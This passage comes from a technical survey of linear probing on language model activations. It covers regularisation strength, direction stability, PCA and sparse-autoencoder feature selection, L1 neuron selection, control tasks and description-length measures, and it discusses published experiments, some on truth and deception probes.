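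Stopping the optimiser early has much the same effect as a penalty. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 with balanced classes, its first step points along the difference between the class means. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that without a penalty it eventually converges to the maximum-margin direction. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows for a wider class of losses that if either gradient descent or the regularised solution under a weakening penalty converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one.

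The probe's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, with the distance between them shrinking in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves that distance but cuts the loss about a thousandfold, so the direction may still be changing when the training loss looks negligible. Soudry and colleagues add that optimisers other than gradient descent, such as Adam, can favour a different direction, and that treating the offset as one more coefficient also changes the solution. The optimiser and the stopping rule therefore affect the direction of an "unregularised" probe as well as the size of its coefficients.

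### Tuning λ on real activations

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of λ matters in practice. RAPTOR is ordinary logistic regression on standardised activations, with λ tuned separately for each layer. It tries 100 penalty strengths spanning six orders of magnitude and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the stronger penalty if there is a tie. It then refits the probe on the training and validation sets together.

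The experiment covered six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and six datasets: film-review sentiment, statements about cities, common claims, counterfactual statements, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. The experimenters trained a probe at every layer and repeated everything with five random splits. One baseline used the same procedure with a fixed penalty equivalent to scikit-learn's default. Another was a mean-difference probe on unstandardised activations with its threshold halfway between the class means.

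| RAPTOR's gain in accuracy over | Averaged over layers | At the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 3.52 points | 3.08 points |
| Mean difference | 7.15 points | 3.96 points |

Which of the two baselines scored higher depended on the concept, which the averages don't show. On common claims, the mean-difference probe beat the fixed-λ probe at the best layer in all six models. On sarcasm, the fixed-λ probe won in all six, by between 3 and 6 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the mean-difference probe scored 70.2% on common claims and 87.2% on sarcasm, the fixed-λ probe 67.4% and 93.2%, and the tuned probe 73.5% and 93.4%. A default penalty can therefore be nearly optimal for one concept but reduce accuracy by several points on another in the same model.

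The comparison with a fixed λ isolates the effect of the penalty well because everything else stays the same. The comparison with the mean difference also changes how the activations are scaled and how the threshold is set, so the 7.15 points can't all be attributed to λ. Both comparisons use random splits in which the same city or person can appear in the training and test sets. Gao and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark without these overlaps, and RAPTOR's lead over a more complex nonlinear method on the counterfactual statements fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. They did not rerun the fixed-λ or mean-difference probes without the overlaps.

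The weak-penalty limit is relevant to these datasets because the training set was linearly separable in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer that the experimenters checked.

### Stability of the direction

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a probe keeps its direction when the training data change slightly. For each layer, they refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the examples. They measured directional stability as the average absolute cosine between pairs of the resulting directions. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the probe with the fixed λ. The mean-difference probe was the most stable of the three, at 0.99.

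These figures are less reassuring than they look, because any two of the refitted probes share about 80% of their examples. For a mean-difference probe, this overlap gives the sampling errors in the two directions a correlation of 0.8, so a direction made entirely of noise would still score about 0.8. The score that noise alone would produce is harder to calculate for logistic regression, but shared examples raise its score as well.

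Fitting probes to separate halves of the data and comparing their directions tests how stable those directions are. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does this with examples divided by topic. For English text in one model, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic regression with a fixed penalty. For Yoruba text in the same model, the corresponding cosines were 0.11 and −0.02, so using mean differences does not guarantee a stable direction either.

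To explain how λ affects stability, Gao and colleagues analyse a simplified model. The activations are Gaussian, with independent dimensions of equal variance, and a logistic formula with one true direction generates the labels. Any fitted w then has a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. (This σ is a length, not the logistic function.) The cosine between the fitted and true directions is α/√(α² + σ²). In high dimensions, the perpendicular parts of two probes trained on separate samples are almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the probes is about

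α² / (α² + σ²).

As n and d grow together, α and σ approach values that depend only on n/d, λ and the strength of the signal. Changing λ changes both lengths, but for a given signal strength only their ratio affects accuracy. If the labels contain no noise, a probe with α = σ has an accuracy of 75% and a stability of 0.5, and one with α = 3σ has an accuracy of 90% and a stability of 0.9. Accuracy can rise and then fall as λ increases, which is a reason to tune λ.

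In this simplified model, stability and accuracy improve together, but in the experiment the mean-difference probe was the most stable and, on average, the least accurate. Much of this gap arises because the model assumes independent dimensions. When dimensions are correlated, a mean-difference probe can converge on a direction that isn't the best one for classification. In the two-dimensional example, any two mean-difference probes trained on unlimited data would have a cosine of 1, but both would still be only 69% accurate. High stability therefore shows only that sampling noise is low. Gao and colleagues use the Gaussian model to explain trends, not to choose λ, and they don't claim that activations follow it.

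They did test one of the theory's predictions on real activations, that accuracy follows n/d. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they trained probes on six fractions of the data and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 means the prediction put the sample sizes in exactly the right order.

These results give only limited support to the prediction, because the correlation reported for each combination is the best over a grid of penalties and each sweep has only six sample sizes. Accuracy usually rises with more data, so any prediction that also rises would correlate well with it. The dimension d was fixed within each sweep, so the test can't distinguish dependence on n/d from dependence on n alone. A better test would vary both n and d and check whether probes with the same n/d have the same accuracy.

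### What equal accuracy leaves undecided

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* how much a probe can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and trained logistic probes on its activations for true and false statements. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 with three different penalties and with no penalty.

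To see what each probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then compared each penalised probe's top 30 with the unpenalised probe's. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of features on either list. It was 0.62 (about 23 shared features) for the weakest penalty, 0.43 (about 18) for one ten times stronger and 0.07 (about 4) for one a hundred times stronger.

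Tiwari and colleagues therefore set the logistic probe aside, despite its accuracy. They wanted to attribute the model's behaviour to specific features, but the features the probe relies on depend on the choice of penalty. They instead used a truth direction from earlier work, found by regressing activations on whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. With balanced data, this is a kind of mean difference and doesn't require choosing λ.

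The sweep did not include held-out accuracy, and near-perfect training accuracy is weak evidence when d is in the thousands. A top-30 list can also change a lot when the underlying direction changes only moderately. Still, the result fits the geometry of separable data, where the penalty can change the probe's direction without reducing training accuracy.

A direction found without a tunable penalty is reproducible, but its largest components are not necessarily the ones the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the truth direction from the activations, 18% of the model's answers changed. Removing the 16 features best aligned with that direction changed about 6% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and how strongly each was active changed nearly 18%. The two sets shared only three features.

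The best direction for reading a property may also be a poor one for changing it. In the two-dimensional example, the optimal probe is (1, −0.9), but the classes differ only along (1, 0). Pushing an activation along the probe's direction would also shift the second dimension, which is unrelated to the label. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering three models, which means adding directions from their family to the models' activations, while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This fits Marks and Tegmark's earlier finding that the mean-difference direction had over twice the causal effect of a similarly accurate logistic one.

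For sentiment, however, an intermediate λ gave a direction with a steering effect 27% to 56% stronger than that of the mean difference. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering. An analyst who only needs a classifier can choose λ on validation data and accept whatever direction results. To claim that a direction is *the* model's representation of truth or deception, an analyst should also show that the direction agrees across separate samples and a range of penalties, and that changing the activations along it changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

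## Reducing the dimensions before probing

A penalty softly reduces a probe's dimensions by discouraging it from using some directions. Many analysts instead reduce the number of dimensions directly, before fitting the probe. They keep the principal components with the most variance, select a few neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, or, if the data are contrast pairs, keep the main direction along which paired examples differ. With fewer dimensions, the probe has fewer ways to fit noise, but it can no longer detect a property that lies in the discarded ones.

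### Principal components followed by a classifier

To apply PCA, an analyst subtracts the average activation from each activation and finds the direction along which the results vary most. This direction is the first component, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. The analyst keeps the first m components, describes each activation by its m coordinates along them, and fits an ordinary classifier to these coordinates, which is the only step that uses the labels.

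Suppose the class means are 3 standard deviations apart after the optimal adjustment for covariance (D = 3), so that the best possible probe is 93% accurate. Replacing d with m in the earlier approximation for a covariance-adjusted probe gives its accuracy after PCA, if the components themselves are already known:

| Components kept | Share of D² they carry | Accuracy, n = 400 | Accuracy, n = 10,000 |
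|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 300 | 100% | 74% | 93% |
| 50 | 5% | 59% | 63% |

Keeping 300 components raises accuracy slightly with 10,000 labels but lowers it by 15 points with 400. In the last row, the property lies mostly outside the first 50 components, and no number of labels would raise the accuracy above 63%.

PCA can discard the more predictive direction. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the first principal component carries 90% of the variance, but this is mostly noise that the two dimensions share. A probe that uses only the first component is 61% accurate, compared with 84% for the second component alone and 87% for both.

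A low score after PCA is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a property, because the model may represent it along low-variance directions that PCA dropped. This can happen with the exclusive-or of two other properties. To check, an analyst can add components or fit a penalised probe to the full activations, and see whether the score rises.

### How many components to keep

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derived when compression helps. In their model, an analyst fits PCA to unlabelled activations and then fits an unpenalised linear regression to n separate labelled ones. One direction has more variance than any other. The results hold in the limit where m, n, d and the number of unlabelled activations grow together.

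The error in the fitted coefficients has three parts. Some of the signal is missing, because it lies outside the retained components or because there are too few labels to recover it. Some of the discarded signal correlates with the retained components and distorts their coefficients. The third part is noise, which includes label noise and the rest of the discarded signal, multiplied by

min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|.

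This factor is 0.11 when m is a tenth of n and 9 when m is nine tenths of n. It grows without limit as m approaches n, then falls as m passes n, reaching 1 at m = 2n. Keeping about as many components as there are labelled examples is therefore the worst choice for a probe without a penalty.

PCA also needs enough unlabelled data to find the important direction. Suppose d = 5,120 and this direction has three times the variance of any other. By the formula that Njaradi and colleagues use, the first component contains no information about this direction if there are fewer than 1,280 unlabelled activations. With 5,120 activations, the first component is 45 degrees from the true direction, and with 51,200 it is about 15.5 degrees away.

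When the label depends on the high-variance direction, the best number of PCA components varies with the amount of labelled and unlabelled data. If both are scarce, PCA can't find the right direction, so it is best to keep all the components. With plenty of unlabelled data but few labels, it is best to keep only a few. With many labels, the regression can estimate all the coefficients, so compression helps little. Stronger compression works better when the labels are noisier, and weaker compression works better when the label is less closely linked to the high-variance direction.

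Njaradi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They trained linear probes for film-review sentiment on the last layer's principal components. With 2,000 labels, later checkpoints benefited from stronger compression. When the labelled sets were much larger, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to a weak link between sentiment and the main directions of variance. An analyst with very few labels therefore can't assume that using only a few components is safe.

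Similar patterns appeared on nine language tasks and in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the reported results, PCA with a tuned number of components always matched or beat the full activations. This is weaker evidence for PCA than it seems, because the number was chosen by validation accuracy, and a search that includes the full size can't do worse than the full size on the same validation data. The experiment supports the broad pattern, but the formulas describe regression with one dominant direction and don't give the right number of components (m) for a particular truth or deception probe.

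### Selecting sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and only a few features are active for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. If one feature meant "this statement is false", a probe could use that feature and ignore the rest, which should help most when labels are scarce.

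Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from spotting the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They recorded last-token activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and used existing autoencoders to convert them into about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training examples.

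They compared these feature probes with five methods that used the activations directly:

- logistic regression with the usual squared penalty;
- PCA with at most 100 components, followed by logistic regression without a penalty;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Each method had ten possible settings. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with only the five baselines available and once with the feature probes added. The difference between the two test AUROCs measures what an analyst would gain from having the autoencoder, without using the test set to choose the method.

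With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 and 19 class balances from 5% to 95% positive. The feature probes gave no meaningful average gain at any of them. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, validation scores were no longer trustworthy, so they compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

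At the smallest training sizes, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the experimenters broke ties in favour of the feature probes, so they often picked a feature probe without evidence that it was better. This is a general problem with tuning on few labels, whether to choose a method or a number of components. Among the baselines, logistic regression on the full activations had the best test score most often at layer 20, so a well-chosen penalty usually worked at least as well as reducing the activations to 100 components.

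Feature probes also did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts. One feature almost perfectly separated English texts containing "living room" from those without it, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the experimenters translated the test texts into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase. A probe that relies on one or a few features has few or no others to compensate when one is narrower than its description.

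An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for feature probes on one dataset. It used each feature's maximum over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they took the maximum too, feature probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the features' apparent benefit had come from comparing probes that used the whole text with baselines that used a single token.

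Selecting a single feature helped in one case. The combined vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On those examples, a one-feature probe matched the vote more often than a 128-feature probe, which matched it more often than logistic regression. A probe with one feature has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. Over the whole test set, however, all three probes were about equally accurate.

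Later work mostly supports the negative result. Kantamneni and colleagues had suggested testing on data where the true features are known, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) did so with artificial activations. Logistic regression detected the true features with a mean F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). Because the true features are known, mislabelled text can't explain the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced autoencoders that beat older ones on a separate benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

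*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a feature probe can score well even when training hasn't changed the feature directions. Five features from a fully trained autoencoder gave an accuracy of 0.874, and five from an autoencoder whose feature directions were frozen during training still gave 0.779. With thousands of directions to choose from, selecting features by label can find useful ones even if the autoencoder hasn't learned concepts, so a good score should be interpreted with care. Some studies do report gains from sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these studies use different features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens, so the results need not conflict.

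### Selecting features with the test labels

Kantamneni and colleagues selected features using only the training examples. Selecting features using all the labels before splitting the data can produce high held-out accuracy even when the activations are pure noise.

Suppose a dataset has 100 examples with random labels, 50 in each class, and 5,120 dimensions of independent noise. In any one dimension, the class means differ only by sampling error, which is about 0.2 standard deviations. But the 20 dimensions with the largest differences will average about 0.64 standard deviations, and together they separate the classes by about 0.64 × √20 = 2.9 standard deviations. Because all 100 examples were used to select these dimensions, the gap also appears in the examples later held out for testing. A mean-difference probe trained on 80 of the examples will score roughly 90% on the other 20, although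 its accuracy on new data is 50%.

Geneticists also ran into this problem. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined published claims that two or three genes were enough to recognise a cancer. One dataset had 62 colon tissue samples with measurements for 2,000 genes, an n/d of 0.03. When they selected three genes using all the samples and then cross-validated, the error was 6.5%. When they repeated the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples, the error was about 15%. For a leukaemia dataset, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%. Even the corrected figures may be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan had first narrowed the genes to 400 using all the samples.

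A milder form of the bias arises when an analyst ranks features on the training set but uses the test set to decide how many to keep. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this from selection on the complete dataset and finds both in published work. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a small leak of the milder kind, because they chose the autoencoders and the number of features partly from test scores averaged over many datasets. This leak should have favoured the feature probes, so it can't explain why those probes failed to help.

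Fitting PCA to all the activations before splitting them leaks less, because PCA doesn't use the labels. If the labels are random, expected test accuracy stays at 50% even when the test activations influenced the components. This guarantee doesn't hold for real labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing that doesn't use the labels can make a validation score too high or too low.

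In one simulation, they kept the eight features with the highest variance in the training and validation data combined, then fitted a linear regression. Validation error was higher than the error on new data, sometimes by enough that an analyst would have wrongly rejected the model. In a simplified version with one selected feature, the bias grows in proportion to d/n when d is large and n is fixed. They also cite a 2015 study of gene data in which PCA on the full dataset made results look too good. The bias usually vanishes as n grows, but in many probing datasets n is well below d.

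The remedy, with or without labels, is to compute the mean, the scaling, the components and the selected features from the training examples alone, then apply them unchanged to the test examples. In cross-validation, this means recomputing them in every round. Fitting PCA to a separate collection of unlabelled text is also safe.

### Why the selected neurons change between samples

Another common way to select dimensions is to replace the squared (L2) penalty, λ‖w‖², with the L1 penalty, λ Σ|w_j|, which uses the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The L2 penalty on a coefficient is almost flat near zero, so the probe keeps many small coefficients. The L1 penalty has the same slope however small the coefficient is, so a dimension gets a coefficient of exactly zero unless using it would reduce the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

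L1 selection is unstable when dimensions correlate. Suppose two neurons always have nearly the same value and their coefficients must sum to 2. The L2 penalty is 4λ if one neuron gets the whole coefficient and 2λ if they share it equally, so an L2 probe splits it. The L1 penalty is 2λ either way, so chance differences in the sample determine which neuron gets the coefficient. With a new sample, the resulting paper may name the other neuron, even though the probe's accuracy barely changes.

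Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined a claim that a few neurons detect and influence a model's factual errors. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They fitted an L1 probe to 348,160 neurons from all layers. On three question sets, the probe selected 4 to 10 neurons, and its AUROC ranged from about 0.63 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones.

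The probe could have used other neurons instead. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. To test stability, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five random resamples of each training set. The average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list) was between 0.45 and 0.69, where 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. As in Gao and colleagues' stability test, the resamples share many examples, so lists from new data would probably overlap less.

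Cavus and colleagues also ranked the neurons by their coefficients in an L2 probe. The overlap between the L1 selection and the same number of top L2 neurons ranged from none to a quarter. The L2 probe may spread its weight over groups of similar neurons, which would explain the low overlap, so this result doesn't show that the L1 probe chose badly. They don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a close partner, so it's unclear whether the selected neurons are unusual in having one.

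A probe trained on the web questions reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones, even though the L1 probes for those two sets had no neurons in common. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. These results support using such a probe as a detector and suggest that the neurons have a small effect on the answers, but they don't support the claim that the model's tendency to make things up is located in those particular neurons.

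A simple way to check whether selected neurons are special is to compare them with random ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found that a grammar probe could work with about ten L1-selected neurons. Probes on random sets of the same size also performed better than guessing, though the advantage of the selected neurons grew as the sets got smaller. Information about grammar was spread widely through the model, and the L1 penalty selected an efficient sample of it.

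### PCA on the differences within pairs

The last reduction keeps a single direction and needs almost no labels. For each claim, the analyst writes one prompt that ends by calling it true and one that ends by calling it false, then records the last-token activations x⁺ and x⁻. Each group has its own average, μ⁺ and μ⁻. The analyst computes

δ = (x⁺ − μ⁺) − (x⁻ − μ⁻)

for every pair and takes the first principal component of these differences as the probe's direction. Anything the two prompts share, such as the topic of the claim, cancels in the subtraction. Removing the averages cancels the constant difference between the words "true" and "false". What remains should depend on whether the ending is right. PCA can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the analyst still needs a few labels or some other evidence to choose the sign.

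The method assumes that truth causes more variation in δ than anything else. Suppose that truth shifts δ by 2 units either way along one direction, and that the claim's political leaning shifts it by 3 units either way along a perpendicular direction. The variances along these directions are 4 and 9, so the first component follows political leaning. If leaning and truth are unrelated, the probe's accuracy at detecting truth is 50%. More pairs would make the direction more stable but would not improve this accuracy.

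Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared PCA on pairs with other methods that use no labels, or only labels from an easier task. When they asked the model whether political statements were accurate, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the labels for political leaning better than the labels for accuracy. When they asked whether reader comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

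Canavan and colleagues also added distracting features, unrelated to correctness, to solutions of school mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They attribute these differences to how salient each feature is to the model. But they infer salience from the same results, so the explanation needs an independent measure of salience, such as the variance of δ along each feature's direction.

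The ensembles combined the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of using only the first, either by majority agreement or according to how well each component did on an easy labelled task. They did better on the political statements, which suggests that later components held information about accuracy that the first one lacked. They did not solve the problem reliably on the other datasets.

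The mix of true and false claims also matters. If every claim in the training set is true, truth contributes the same amount to every pair, and subtracting the averages removes it. PCA probes did get much worse when all the mathematics solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as on a balanced set, which the same argument can't explain.

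## Probe capacity, control tasks and selectivity

Penalties and dimension reduction limit what a probe can fit, but an analyst still needs to know how much it can learn by itself. A probe's capacity is the range of labellings it can learn. A high-capacity probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the language model's representations for little more than telling inputs apart. The standard check is a control task, which pairs the same inputs with random labels. This works well for labels on individual words but is often uninformative for labels on whole texts.

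### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while studying grammar in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label every time the word occurred. If "dog" was assigned "verb", it was labelled a verb in every training and test sentence.

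A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the results were as follows:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
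|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and its far greater ability to memorise could easily explain that difference.

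The linear probe's 71.2% is also high. The training set had about 950,000 words and the activations had 1,024 dimensions, so n/d was above 900, far too high for a hyperplane to separate the examples if each had its own random label. But all occurrences of a word share one label here, and a few hundred common words make up much of ordinary text, so the probe had much less to memorise than n independent labels.

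Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of making the network probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked best and barely reduced accuracy. Weight decay, the squared penalty from the earlier sections, also helped, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences helped too, because a general rule about grammar takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. Selectivity therefore depends on n as well as on the type of probe.

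Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of limiting probes at the time. It did not reliably help the networks, and it lowered the two-hidden-layer network's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early made little difference on parts of speech but helped the networks on a second task.

In that second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. With a penalty chosen to raise selectivity, the network still scored 90.5% on the real task, higher than the unpenalised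 bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract, and that a network is sometimes the better choice despite its low selectivity.

ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes found parts of speech slightly more accurately in the first layer (97.2%) than in the second (96.6%), but selectivity was 26.0 in the first and 31.4 in the second. A word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and identity is a strong clue to part of speech. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. Probes on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors were 96.3% accurate, close to the result for the second layer, but their selectivity was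 20.6.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label y and the activation x:

I(y; x) = H(y) − H(y | x).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss on new data is

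loss = H(y | x) + KL,

where KL is the extra loss that arises because the probe's probabilities aren't the true ones. KL is never negative, so a probe with a lower loss always gives a closer estimate of the information. On this view, an analyst should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the perfect solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the label a word had in training, and the most common label for words that were not in the training data. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising words, even though remembering individual words is part of knowing a language.

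Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one can recover the sentence from its activations. Under the theory of Pimentel and colleagues, the activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the model has learned. A perfect probe would reveal facts only about the language, not the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract a property. They concede that many researchers who prefer simple probes already had this in mind.

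"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes a control function instead of random labels. The control function keeps the real labels but replaces the activations with a less informative representation. The paper compares multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English parts of speech, the entropy of the labels was 3.61 bits. The remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the labels' entropy.

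In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimated contribution of context was zero or negative. The true contribution can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to finite training sets, from which the probe couldn't fully learn to use BERT's activations. So an estimate of information depends on n and on the probe, as accuracy does.

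Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's original worry. Substituting one of the formulas above into the other gives

loss = H(y) − I(y; x) + KL.

A low loss can come from a large I, meaning the activations are informative, or from a small KL, meaning the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

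Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that random labels and degraded activations are equivalent controls, because the errors in the two methods have the same form and differ only by constants if the randomisation is perfect. Their derivation assumes the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word determines its label and the activation identifies the word, so this assumption fails once the labels are drawn.

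The experimental evidence that the two criteria agree is also weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, their rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave equally low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. A probe selected by one criterion could easily be poor by the other.

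### What a control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*. They turned each example into a question for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Instead of training a classifier on activations, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make the model answer with the right label. They then repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

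| Probe | Trained model, real | Trained model, control | Reset model, real | Reset model, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |

The prompting probe had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, which suggests that it learned the most by itself. On the reset model, however, it did little better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it learned the least. These results conflict because the control-task score depends on the activations as well as the probe. A probe must recognise a word to remember its label, and a trained model makes that easier.

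This explains why selectivity can be negative for a property that a model does represent. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for two measures of sentence structure had negative selectivity at every stage of training in two models, because words were easier to decode than sentence structure. Selectivity for both measures still rose steadily as the models trained, so its change over training was more informative than its sign.

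### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can use a probe to compress the message.

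In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. Bob has nothing to learn from at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain after every block. The total length is

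L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_(t_i+1), …, y_(t_(i+1)) | x), with i running from 1 to S−1,

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i examples gives to the labels in the next block.

Suppose the labels of 1,000 examples, each with two possible values, are sent in blocks that end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe's average loss on the three later blocks is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label, they need 80, 100 and 120 bits, which brings the total to 400. A probe that learns more slowly, with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, needs 500 bits in total. Both probes predict the last block equally well, but the first has a shorter code because it needed fewer examples to reach that loss. Description length therefore summarises the whole learning curve, not just its end as accuracy does.

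Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large network probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
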